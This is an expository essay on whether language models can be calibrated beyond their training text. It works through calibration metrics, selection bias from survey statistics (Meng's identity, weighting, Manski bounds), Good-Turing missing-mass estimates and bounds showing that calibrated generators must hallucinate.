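# Whether AI models trained on human text can be calibrated beyond what humans know

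## What calibration means and where written knowledge ends

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and can then answer questions in ordinary language. Most of the information such a model holds about the world comes from what people chose to write down, which is an uneven sample of what is true. People write at length about some places and subjects and hardly at all about others, and researchers leave many of their results unpublished. The sample also omits anything that nobody has discovered.

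A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the claims prove true, so about 70% of the claims given 70% should hold up. Asking whether a language model can be calibrated on claims that its training text covers thinly, leaves out or could not contain raises two questions: how much the model can get right beyond its text, and whether its probabilities match how often it is right. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If it picks at random among four options and gives each pick 25%, it is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about the subject. A model that has learned enough to answer 90% of questions correctly is still overconfident if it gives every answer 100%.

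### Scoring a probability

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration has to be judged over many predictions because a single one is either right or wrong, and neither result shows that 0.8 was the wrong confidence. Real data nearly always offer only one outcome per case. For this reason, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built artificial worlds for *ProbabilityBench* in which they could compute the true probability of every outcome. Without known probabilities, researchers have to group predictions and compare the average confidence in each group with the fraction that were correct.

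The usual comparison is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 48 of them right (80%), then assigns 60% confidence to another 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The first group is off by 0.10 and the second by 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the 100 answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

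Discrimination, unlike calibration, is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have confidences of 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 40%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four confidences leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but changes the calibration considerably.

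Forecasters can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and still be badly calibrated. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained after 7% of the forecasts below 20%, and after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The high forecasts were followed by rain more often than the low ones, but they were still much too high.

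The same paper introduced a score that depends on both properties. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so the score rewards honesty. With q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and reporting certainty scores 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory of such scores. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster optimises its expected score by reporting its true probability,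 and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Using the plain gap instead of the squared one rewards exaggeration, because with q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.42 on average and reporting certainty still scores 0.30.

A base-rate forecaster gives every question the overall frequency of "yes". In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but unable to distinguish rainy occasions from dry ones, with an AUROC of 0.5. Their Brier score would have been 0.21, worse than the 0.095 for the actual forecasts. Both scores are half of Brier's own figures because his scale runs from 0 to 2.

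Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds of weather. One forecaster saw the current state of the atmosphere and another used only the long-run climate, yet a standard calibration check could not tell them apart. The paper advises seeking the sharpest, or most concentrated, forecasts that calibration allows. Similarly, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a language model has a calibration error of exactly zero on a benchmark if every answer is given the model's overall accuracy on that benchmark as its confidence.

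### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A weather forecaster announces a probability. Because of how developers train language models, it is less obvious where a model's probability should come from.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. The resulting probabilities estimate what a writer would put next, not what is true. If most of what people wrote on a subject were mistaken, a perfect predictor of text would reproduce the mistake with high probability.

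The model then goes through post-training, which is further training on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for success at a task. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant, and it can improve or damage calibration. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this sequence for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. The company's training material includes public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, so "trained on human text" is now a simplification. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data, though individual datasets can end at different dates.

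*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups methods for measuring a model's confidence into three types: token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and percentages the model states.

Token probabilities seem a natural measure of a model's confidence, since the model computes them anyway. For an answer several tokens long, researchers can take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. Or they can show the model its own answer and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got encouraging results with this second method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They also found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format.

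Token scores depend heavily on the prompt format. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, and the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Outsiders often cannot obtain these numbers. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude models have never returned token probabilities, Gemini stopped returning them at version 3.1 Pro, and several GPT releases still do.

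Getting a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes only a prompt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 unpublished four-option questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The best (lowest) Brier score was 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and giving 25% each time.

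The remaining option is output consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If 12 of 16 attempts agree, the confidence is 75%. The evidence on this measure is mixed. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions. Agreement over 16 attempts had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated percentages and 0.596 for the True/False method. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports much less favorable results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, from 2025. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time.

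The type of question may explain part of the difference. With four options, a bias toward one letter can produce agreement, whereas guesses at an open question can differ in many ways. Ding's data fit this explanation, since agreement tracked correctness better on competition mathematics, where the answer could be any of a thousand integers. A more basic limit is that agreement measures uncertainty only where training has left the model's answers varied. If most of the text repeats an error, the model can give that error in all sixteen of its answers.

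### Calibrated on average, wrong where it matters

A calibration result therefore applies only to a particular model, a way of reading its confidence and a set of questions. For knowledge beyond the training text, the set of questions is the main problem. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of its answers to 1,000 questions, and its training text covers the subjects of 900 questions well and those of the other 100 thinly.

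| Questions | Number | Stated confidence | Right | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 900 | 80% | 765 (85%) | 5 points too low | 0.13 |
| Thinly covered | 100 | 80% | 35 (35%) | 45 points too high | 0.43 |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 800 (80%) | none | 0.16 |

The ECE over all 1,000 questions is zero because the model's slight underconfidence on many questions cancels its large overconfidence on a few. On the thinly covered questions, the model would have done far better by giving 50% to everything, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the answers are. If it gave 85% to the well-covered questions and 35% to the thinly covered ones, its overall Brier score would fall from 0.16 to 0.1375, and nine-tenths of that improvement would come from the 100 thinly covered questions.

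The cancellation happens in real data. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined computer-security answers to which a confidence predictor had given 70–80%. Average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% otherwise. Confidence was about 76% in both groups, even though the predictor had already been through a correction designed to calibrate it topic by topic.

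So "reliably calibrated" has to mean calibrated within groups. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the term multicalibration for calibration within every group in a specified collection, where groups may overlap. Their concern was fairness. For example, a lender who assigns every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying is calibrated for that community but turns away its good borrowers.

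A model cannot be calibrated on every group of questions, because one such group is the questions it gets wrong, and on those any confidence above zero is too high. It is fair to require calibration only on groups that someone could identify in advance from the available data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city complains that her sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's but were given a higher chance of rain. However, nobody could have picked out those days beforehand. Questions about thinly covered topics do form an identifiable group, at least roughly, since a developer can count how many documents mention a town or a language before anyone asks about it.

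Calibration within groups is hard to check. Some measures multiply each group's gap by its share of the questions, which gives both groups in the example above the same score of 0.045 (0.9 × 0.05 and 0.1 × 0.45). *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports a worst-group ECE, which divides by group size and would be 0.45 here. Small groups also give noisy results. Dai and colleagues measured a positive multicalibration error even for the true probabilities, purely from sampling. With 100 questions and 35% accuracy, the margin of error is about nine points either way, enough to hide a 5-point gap but not a 45-point one. Testing a thin domain properly takes many questions with known answers, which are scarcest in thin domains.

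### Four kinds of question beyond the text

People know many things that hardly anyone writes about. One ConfidenceBench question asks for the colour of the kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Passers-by could have answered it. On the 50 questions of this sort, a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got 28% right. The stronger models tended to give a probability of 25%, the value for a pure guess, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that they were right far more often than that. General knowledge may have narrowed the options, or the wrong options may have been too easy to spot. Researchers can test calibration on such questions by collecting answers from people who know them, then comparing a model's calibration there with its calibration on well-covered subjects.

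Some findings are never published. A company might finish a drug trial, see no effect and file the report away. The result itself made publication less likely, so the gap in the written record isn't random. A model trained on every published trial could still be too optimistic about the drug. To test for this, researchers would need to find the unpublished results in trial registers or regulators' archives and score the model against all the results, including those missing from its training text.

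Questions about a trial still under way are different because nobody knows the answer yet, but somebody should by a certain date. The same is true of elections and next year's inflation rate. Researchers can test a model's calibration on these questions as they would a weather forecaster's, by recording each probability, waiting for the outcome, and applying a proper scoring rule. The main precaution is to make sure the answer isn't in the training data or in documents the model can look up. Once a trial ends, the question may become one with a published answer, or one whose answer only the company knows because it withheld the results.

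Finally, some questions, such as what language the builders of Stonehenge spoke, have no answer in sight. Without outcomes to compare against, nobody can compute a calibration score, so the available tests are indirect. One tests coherence. If a model can only get a two-step question right by getting its last step right, its confidence in the whole answer should not exceed its confidence in that step. Matta and colleagues found that their Qwen model's output consistency broke this rule on 31% of questions. A model that fails such a test must have some probabilities wrong, but passing is weak evidence of calibration, because coherent probabilities can still be far from the truth. The other test scores a model on questions that were once just as open and have since been settled, which helps only as far as those questions resemble the ones still open.

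## What survey statistics say about learning from a selected sample

Most of the people pollsters call never answer, so pollsters have to judge a whole population from those who do. Anyone reading a scientific literature with unpublished findings faces much the same problem. Survey statisticians have worked out how far off such a judgement can be and what it takes to correct it.

Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 30 are true. For simplicity, assume every test gives the right answer, so there are 30 positive results and 70 null results (no detectable effect). Journals publish 90% of the positives and 10% of the nulls. The published record then holds 27 positives and 7 nulls, so 79% of published results are positive. A model that matched this record perfectly would give a hypothesis of this kind a 79% chance of being true, when the right figure is 30%.

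Testing the model on more published results would not reveal the mistake, as long as journals selected those results in the same way. About 79% of them would also be positive, so the calibration error would be close to zero. But over all 100 hypotheses, the model's estimates are 49 points too high. Its Brier score is 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning every hypothesis a probability of 50%. It does worst on the 66 hypotheses whose results were not published, because only 3 of those are true.

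### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Each case in the population has a value G, which in the example is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. It also has an indicator R, which is 1 if the case entered the record and 0 if it did not. The average of R over the population is f, the fraction recorded. The average of G among the recorded cases is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G gives

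error = [mean(R × G) − mean(R) × mean(G)] / f

The quantity in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their two standard deviations. An indicator that is 1 in a fraction f of cases has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f), so

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

ρ is the correlation between inclusion and outcome, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The middle factor shrinks as the record covers more of the population. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, however it was selected. In the example, f is 0.34, ρ is 0.77 and σ is 0.46, so the gap is 0.77 × 1.39 × 0.46 ≈ 0.49, or 49 points.

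A correlation of 0.77 is very large, but far smaller ones cause serious errors in large populations. Meng's main case is the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly guesses that the late polls together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the race was even, and 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters responded compared with 1.05% of everyone else, the correlation between responding and supporting Trump would be about −0.005. The polls would then understate his share by 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points.

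The effective sample size is f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), where f is the share of the population that responds and ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer given. By this formula, 2.3 million responses are worth about 400 random ones. In an even race, a random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, or 2.5 points when n is 400. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million responses is less than a tenth of a point, which would make the wrong answer look almost certain. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

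Random sampling avoids the problem by making ρ tiny. Its average is zero, and its typical size is about 1/√N for a population of N, or roughly 0.00007 for the US electorate. When people choose whether to respond, the correlation is very unlikely to be that small. With a correlation of 0.05, responses from half the electorate, about 115 million people, would be no more informative than 400 random ones.

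The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt that adding more text will correct the bias in a collection. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes real training collections as convenience samples with complex selection biases. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses Meng's identity to explain why adding training data can fail to help.

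No one can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because R is 1 for everything in it. This problem arises when researchers evaluate AI systems on a labelled subset of cases. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the correlation between being labelled and the outcome was only 0.029. But labelling more cases did not remove the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

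### Vaccination surveys and election polls

Occasionally the true figure becomes known later, and statisticians can then calculate ρ. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues did this in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) by comparing COVID-19 vaccination surveys with official US counts. One survey that recruited through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, or by 14 to 20 points allowing for errors in the official count. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey was 14 points too high, and a much smaller Axios-Ipsos poll was off by 4.2 points. For estimating the national rate, the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10.

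Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for the vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points, and 24 of the surveys significantly overestimated the rate.

The statisticians Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), whose group ran the Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems* to the way critics had judged it. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect local trends quickly, and a constant bias largely cancels out in week-to-week comparisons. The draft they were answering had put the survey's effective sample size at 20, which is too few people to rank 50 states. They calculated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. It would have needed more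 than 70,000 people early in the campaign, nearly 4,000 on 27 March 2021, when the states were hard to tell apart, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. The US survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the level of vaccination and 10,113 for the week-to-week change. The Indian survey's medians were 2 and 1,922. Its ρ was about half the US survey's, but it reached a much smaller fraction of the population, so its estimates were less accurate.

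Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that Meng's identity assumes the recorded values are correct. They imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. If half the population is vaccinated, even a perfect random sample will overestimate the vaccination rate by 50 percentage points, and anyone using the identity will attribute to selection an error that comes from false answers. Written text leaves out some truths and also contains falsehoods, so selection cannot explain the whole gap between text and truth.

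Election polls show that selection bias can be hard to remove. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied Meng's identity to a 60,000-person survey about the 2024 US presidential election. The survey's organisers had chosen respondents from an online panel to resemble American adults on characteristics such as gender and race. After an adjustment for turnout, the correlation between responding and voting for Trump was still −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016.

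Without that adjustment, the effective sample size was between 12 and 27 in every state, although the actual samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people. The 4,222 Texans were equivalent to 19 randomly sampled voters, and the 88 people in Wyoming to 17. Some respondents were undecided, which lowers Trump's share in the raw data, but Chooi found that the data still consistently underestimated his support after counting all of them as Trump voters.

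Chooi then estimated the 2024 error from the average correlation in 2016 and subtracted that estimate, a correction that a pollster could have made before the vote. The typical error in Trump's state-level share fell from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because people's willingness to respond had changed little in eight years, and Chooi warns that it may work less well in future elections. The 2016 correlation came from comparing an earlier survey with a known result, and could not have been calculated from the 2024 responses.

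### Weighting the record

The standard remedy for selection is inverse-probability weighting. If a case had probability π of entering the record, the analyst counts it 1/π times, so that it also represents similar cases that were left out. In the running example, each published positive counts 1/0.9 times and each published null counts 10 times. The 27 positives become 30 and the 7 nulls become 70, which recovers the true figure of 30% positive.

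Weighting can correct a selected sample only if the chance of inclusion depends only on features the analyst has recorded. Suppose young people answer polls less often than old people, but the young people who answer vote like those who don't. A pollster who knows each respondent's age and the age distribution of the electorate can correct for this by giving young respondents more weight. The method fails if, among people of the same age, one candidate's supporters are less willing to respond. As *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains, the statistician Donald Rubin formalized this distinction in 1976. Selection bias arises when the probability of the observed pattern of inclusion varies with the missing values.

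In the example, publication depends on the result, which is the harder case. Every published paper reports its result, so an analyst can tell which weight each paper needs, but the publication rates of 90% and 10% have to come from outside the papers. The 34 papers are equally consistent with 79 of the 100 hypotheses being true and journals publishing about a third of all results, whatever they show, in which case no correction is needed.

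Real surveys often fail this condition. Schnell and Klingwort (2023), in *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys*, gave six German survey organisations the same health questionnaire to run. They weighted the responses by region, size of municipality, age, gender and education. Weighting reduced the differences between random and self-selected samples but did not remove them, and the self-selected samples still differed from one another more than random samples should. Health is hard to measure with a web survey because illness can affect whether someone goes online or feels up to answering questions. Two people of the same age and education may therefore have different chances of responding because their health differs.

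The other condition is overlap, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of entering the record. Suppose journals never publish null results. The record then holds only 27 positives, and the weighted share of true hypotheses is 100% whatever weight the analyst chooses, because there are no published nulls to apply the weight to. Someone who knew that researchers had run 100 tests, and that journals publish 90% of positives, could still work out that 30 of the 100 hypotheses were true, but the number of tests would have to come from outside the published record. A register of trials might provide it.

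Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be far off if some selection probabilities are small. If the analyst thinks journals publish 20% of nulls when they publish 10%, the 7 published nulls count as 35 instead of 70, and the estimate rises from 30% to 46%. A ten-point mistake about the publication rate for positives has a much smaller effect. Using 80% instead of 90% gives an estimate of 33%. Chance also matters, because each published null stands for ten. If journals had happened to publish 5 nulls instead of 7, the estimate would have been 38% even with the correct weights.

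### Bounds when nobody knows the selection

Without any knowledge of the selection, an analyst can still work out which answers are possible. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which splits the unknown total into a part that the data reveal and a part that they do not:

P(true) = P(true | published) × P(published) + P(true | unpublished) × P(unpublished)

Of the 100 hypotheses, 27 are true and published. If all 66 unpublished hypotheses are false, 27% of the total are true, and if all of them are true, the figure is 93%. The range is 66 points wide because 66% of the results are missing. Testing a thousand times as many hypotheses would give the same range if they were published at the same rates. Calculating the range requires knowing how many hypotheses researchers tested. Without that number, the upper limit could be anything up to 100%.

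In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) applied the method to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll of 1,532 registered voters from the summer of 2024. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. The pollsters had called more than 113,000 voters, and about 1.4% responded. If we assume nothing about the other 98.6%, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Weighting by age or education cannot narrow this range without assuming that the people who answered resemble those who did not.

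That is a very pessimistic way to read a poll, mainly because analysts nearly always know something about the people who are missing. Dominitz and Manski show how much a modest assumption can reduce the margin. If Trump's support among non-respondents is between 30% and 70%, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If it is no higher than his support among respondents and at most 10 points lower, the estimate is 49.5% with a margin of 5.1 points. The sample size has almost no effect on the margin in the first case and only a small one in the second.

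In the hypothesis example, it would be safe to assume that journals prefer positive results. Unpublished hypotheses are then true no more often than published ones, which narrows the possible share of true hypotheses from 27–93% to 27–79%. A model would learn the answer 79% from the text, which is the highest value consistent with this assumption.

A forecaster usually has to give one number rather than a range. Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range because it has the smallest worst-case error. With no assumptions, the midpoint is 60%, which is twice the true rate. Its Brier score over the 100 hypotheses would be 0.30, much better than the 0.45 from trusting the record but worse than the score from giving every hypothesis 50%. Allowing for missing results can therefore limit overconfidence, but restoring calibration requires information about how the results were selected.

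### Selection on the topic and selection on the result

The comparison between surveys and language models is imperfect because Meng's identity describes the error in a single average, while a language model learns something closer to a huge number of conditional probabilities, each for a particular kind of question. Whether selection distorts those probabilities depends on what causes the selection.

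Suppose the 100 hypotheses come from two fields, 50 from each. Of these, 20 are true in field A and 10 in field B. The table compares two ways journals might choose what to publish. In the first, they publish 80% of the results from field A and 20% of those from field B, regardless of the result. In the second, they publish 90% of positives and 10% of nulls in both fields, as before.

| | Field A | Field B | Both fields |
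|---|---|---|---|
| True among all hypotheses | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| True among published, selection by field | 16 of 40 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| True among published, selection by result | 18 of 21 (86%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 27 of 34 (79%) |

When journals select by field, the overall average is wrong but the rate within each field is right, so a model that distinguishes the fields would be calibrated in each. More generally, *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) states that, without further assumptions, an analyst can recover the probability of an outcome given certain features from selected data if and only if the outcome is independent of selection given those features.

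Uneven coverage of topics is therefore less harmful than the survey results might suggest, but it still causes problems. Field B has only ten published results, so in practice chance could easily move its rate by ten points or more. A model with so few examples may also rely on what it learned from field A, where hypotheses are true twice as often. A field with no published results fails the overlap condition.

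When journals select by result, the rates are wrong within each field, so telling the fields apart does not help. But the odds of a hypothesis being true, meaning the number of true hypotheses divided by the number of false ones, are off by the same factor in every field. If journals publish positives nine times as often as nulls, these odds are multiplied by nine. In field A they go from 20:30 to 18:3, and in field B from 10:40 to 9:4. Field A still looks more promising than field B, so a model trained on the record could keep much of its discrimination while being badly calibrated. Anyone who knew the factor of nine could correct the odds in both fields.

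Reinhart and Tibshirani's defence of their survey has the same structure, since comparisons remain valid when the bias is the same everywhere. If the bias varies, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose journals in field A raised the share of nulls they publish to 60%. The field would then have 18 published positives and 18 published nulls, an apparent rate of 50%. It would look less promising than field B at 69%, although its hypotheses would still be true twice as often as field B's.

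Selection by result also happens outside science. Newspapers report the bridge that collapses and not the thousands that stand, so a model that learned how often bridges fail by counting news stories would greatly overestimate the rate. But text about bridges also includes engineering statistics. A language model differs most from a survey average in this respect, because its training data can include information about what the data leaves out. If a document in the running example reported that journals publish 90% of positive results and 10% of null results, a model trained on it would have the information needed to correct the published rate of 79% positive to the true rate of 30%. Pretraining does little to encourage that correction when the model is predicting the next published result, because 79% of published results are positive, so the model would have to make the correction when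 someone asks it what is true.

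## Estimating how much the text leaves unseen

Pollsters know how many of the people they called did not answer, but the developer of a language model has no list of the facts missing from the training text. Part of this gap can still be measured, because the number of facts that appear only once is a guide to how many new facts more text would bring.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 statements of fact at random from everything people write. Some facts come up repeatedly, and 200 come up exactly once. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw will be a fact that hasn't come up yet. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of draws, which is 200/1,000, or 20%. A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is called a monofact, so the estimate is also known as the monofact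 rate.

The method dates from wartime work on the German Enigma code, according to *Non-Bayesian Parametric Missing-Mass Estimation* (2021), and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, derive the estimate by leaving out one draw at a time, which shows why facts seen once are a guide to facts never seen. Each of the 1,000 statements is removed in turn and compared with the other 999. It counts as new if none of them contains the same fact, which happens only when that fact appears once in the whole sample. So 200 of the 1,000 statements count as new.

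The algebra gives the same answer. If a fact has probability p of coming up on each draw, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Summing over all facts,

expected missing mass after n draws = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

expected monofact rate in n draws = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The second line is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, so the estimate is one draw behind. With 100 equally likely facts and 100 draws, the expected missing mass is 36.6% and the expected monofact rate is 37.0%.

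The estimate is accurate in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error for n draws between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, which for 1,000 draws is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. Its relative error can be large when the missing mass is small. If the true figure is 0.1%, an estimate of 0.3% is off by 0.2 percentage points but is three times the true value. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without some assumption about the source, no estimator is sure to become accurate in relative terms, even as the sample grows.

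The missing mass is a share of draws, not of facts, so it can be low even when most facts are unseen. Suppose 100 well-known facts account for 95% of what people write, and a million obscure ones share the remaining 5%. After 1,000 draws, the researcher has almost certainly seen all 100 well-known facts and about 50 obscure ones, nearly all of them once. The monofact rate is about 5%, which correctly estimates the share of further draws that will be new, but more than 99.9% of the facts are still unseen. Someone who asks about obscure facts far more often than people write about them will ask about unseen facts far more than 5% of the time.

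The researcher must also decide when two statements express the same fact. If two documents give a person's birthday in different words, a program that compares exact wording will count two monofacts where there are none. Feldman and colleagues prove that leaving out one draw at a time also works for estimating the chance that the next statement resembles nothing in the sample, under any definition of resemblance fixed in advance. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proves a related result for statements that resemble those seen a given number of times. Allowing for near-duplicates raises the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

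A developer could also calculate a separate monofact rate for each subject to help identify the thinly covered ones. Feldman and colleagues find that this works for a subject chosen beforehand but can fail when the analyst uses the same data to choose the subject.

### Why a calibrated generator produces falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the monofact rate to partly explain why language models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from the rest of its training text. Arithmetic is different, because a model that has learned the rules can get a sum right without having seen it before.

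The proof describes an idealised world in which each document contains at most one arbitrary fact and the training documents are independent draws from a single error-free source. It also assumes that false statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones, as they do for statements about what someone ate for lunch. The most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training data, every statement not in the data is equally likely to be true.

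Calibration here is a property of what the model generates. Take all the statements that the model produces with some given probability, say one in a million. The model is calibrated if real text also contains those statements with an average probability of one in a million, and if the same holds at every other probability. Kalai and Vempala then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

falsehood rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

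where n is the number of training documents and there are at least eˢ false statements for every true one. Suppose the monofact rate is 20%, there are a million documents, and false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the last two terms come to 0.03 and 0.62 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated generator must produce falsehoods at least 19% of the time. With only 1,000 documents, the last term alone is almost 20 points and the bound falls to about 0.4%.

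The formula holds because a calibrated generator must match the share of real text that consists of facts missing from its training data. On these subjects that share is about 20%, so about 20% of the generator's output must be statements outside the training data. Nearly all such statements are false, and the generator can't tell which are true, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

A model could avoid falsehoods by repeating only facts from its training data. All of its output would then consist of facts that make up 80% of real text, a miscalibration of 20 points, and the bound would fall to zero. A generator of this kind must either produce falsehoods or be miscalibrated, and the two together must add up to roughly the monofact rate.

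Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be made much stronger. They construct a crude generator that repeats a random training fact 80% of the time and produces a random unseen statement the other 20%. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its falsehood rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

The bound does not cover every mistake that models make. Models are known for inventing references to books and articles, but most real references appear in many places, so their monofact rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data. Errors in real training text can also push the falsehood rate above the bound.

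### Guessing and abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to the usual case, where a person asks a model a question and the model can decline to answer. It starts from the observation that producing a correct statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Any generator can serve as a classifier by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. The generator's error rate is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate on a test made up half of true statements from real text and half of random errors.

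Birthdays illustrate how this relates to the monofact rate. Suppose 20% of the true birthday statements are about people whose birthdays are not in the training data. No pattern connects names with dates, so the classifier does best by rejecting every unfamiliar claim. It then wrongly rejects 20% of the true statements, which make up half the test, so its error rate is 10%. Doubling that gives an error rate of at least 20% for the generator.

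The full result has correction terms, as before. With 364 wrong dates for each person and 100 million training examples, these terms lower the bound from 20% to about 18%, minus any miscalibration. This version needs only a weak form of calibration, in which the generator gives high-probability answers about as often as they appear in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards this condition, because a model that failed it could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

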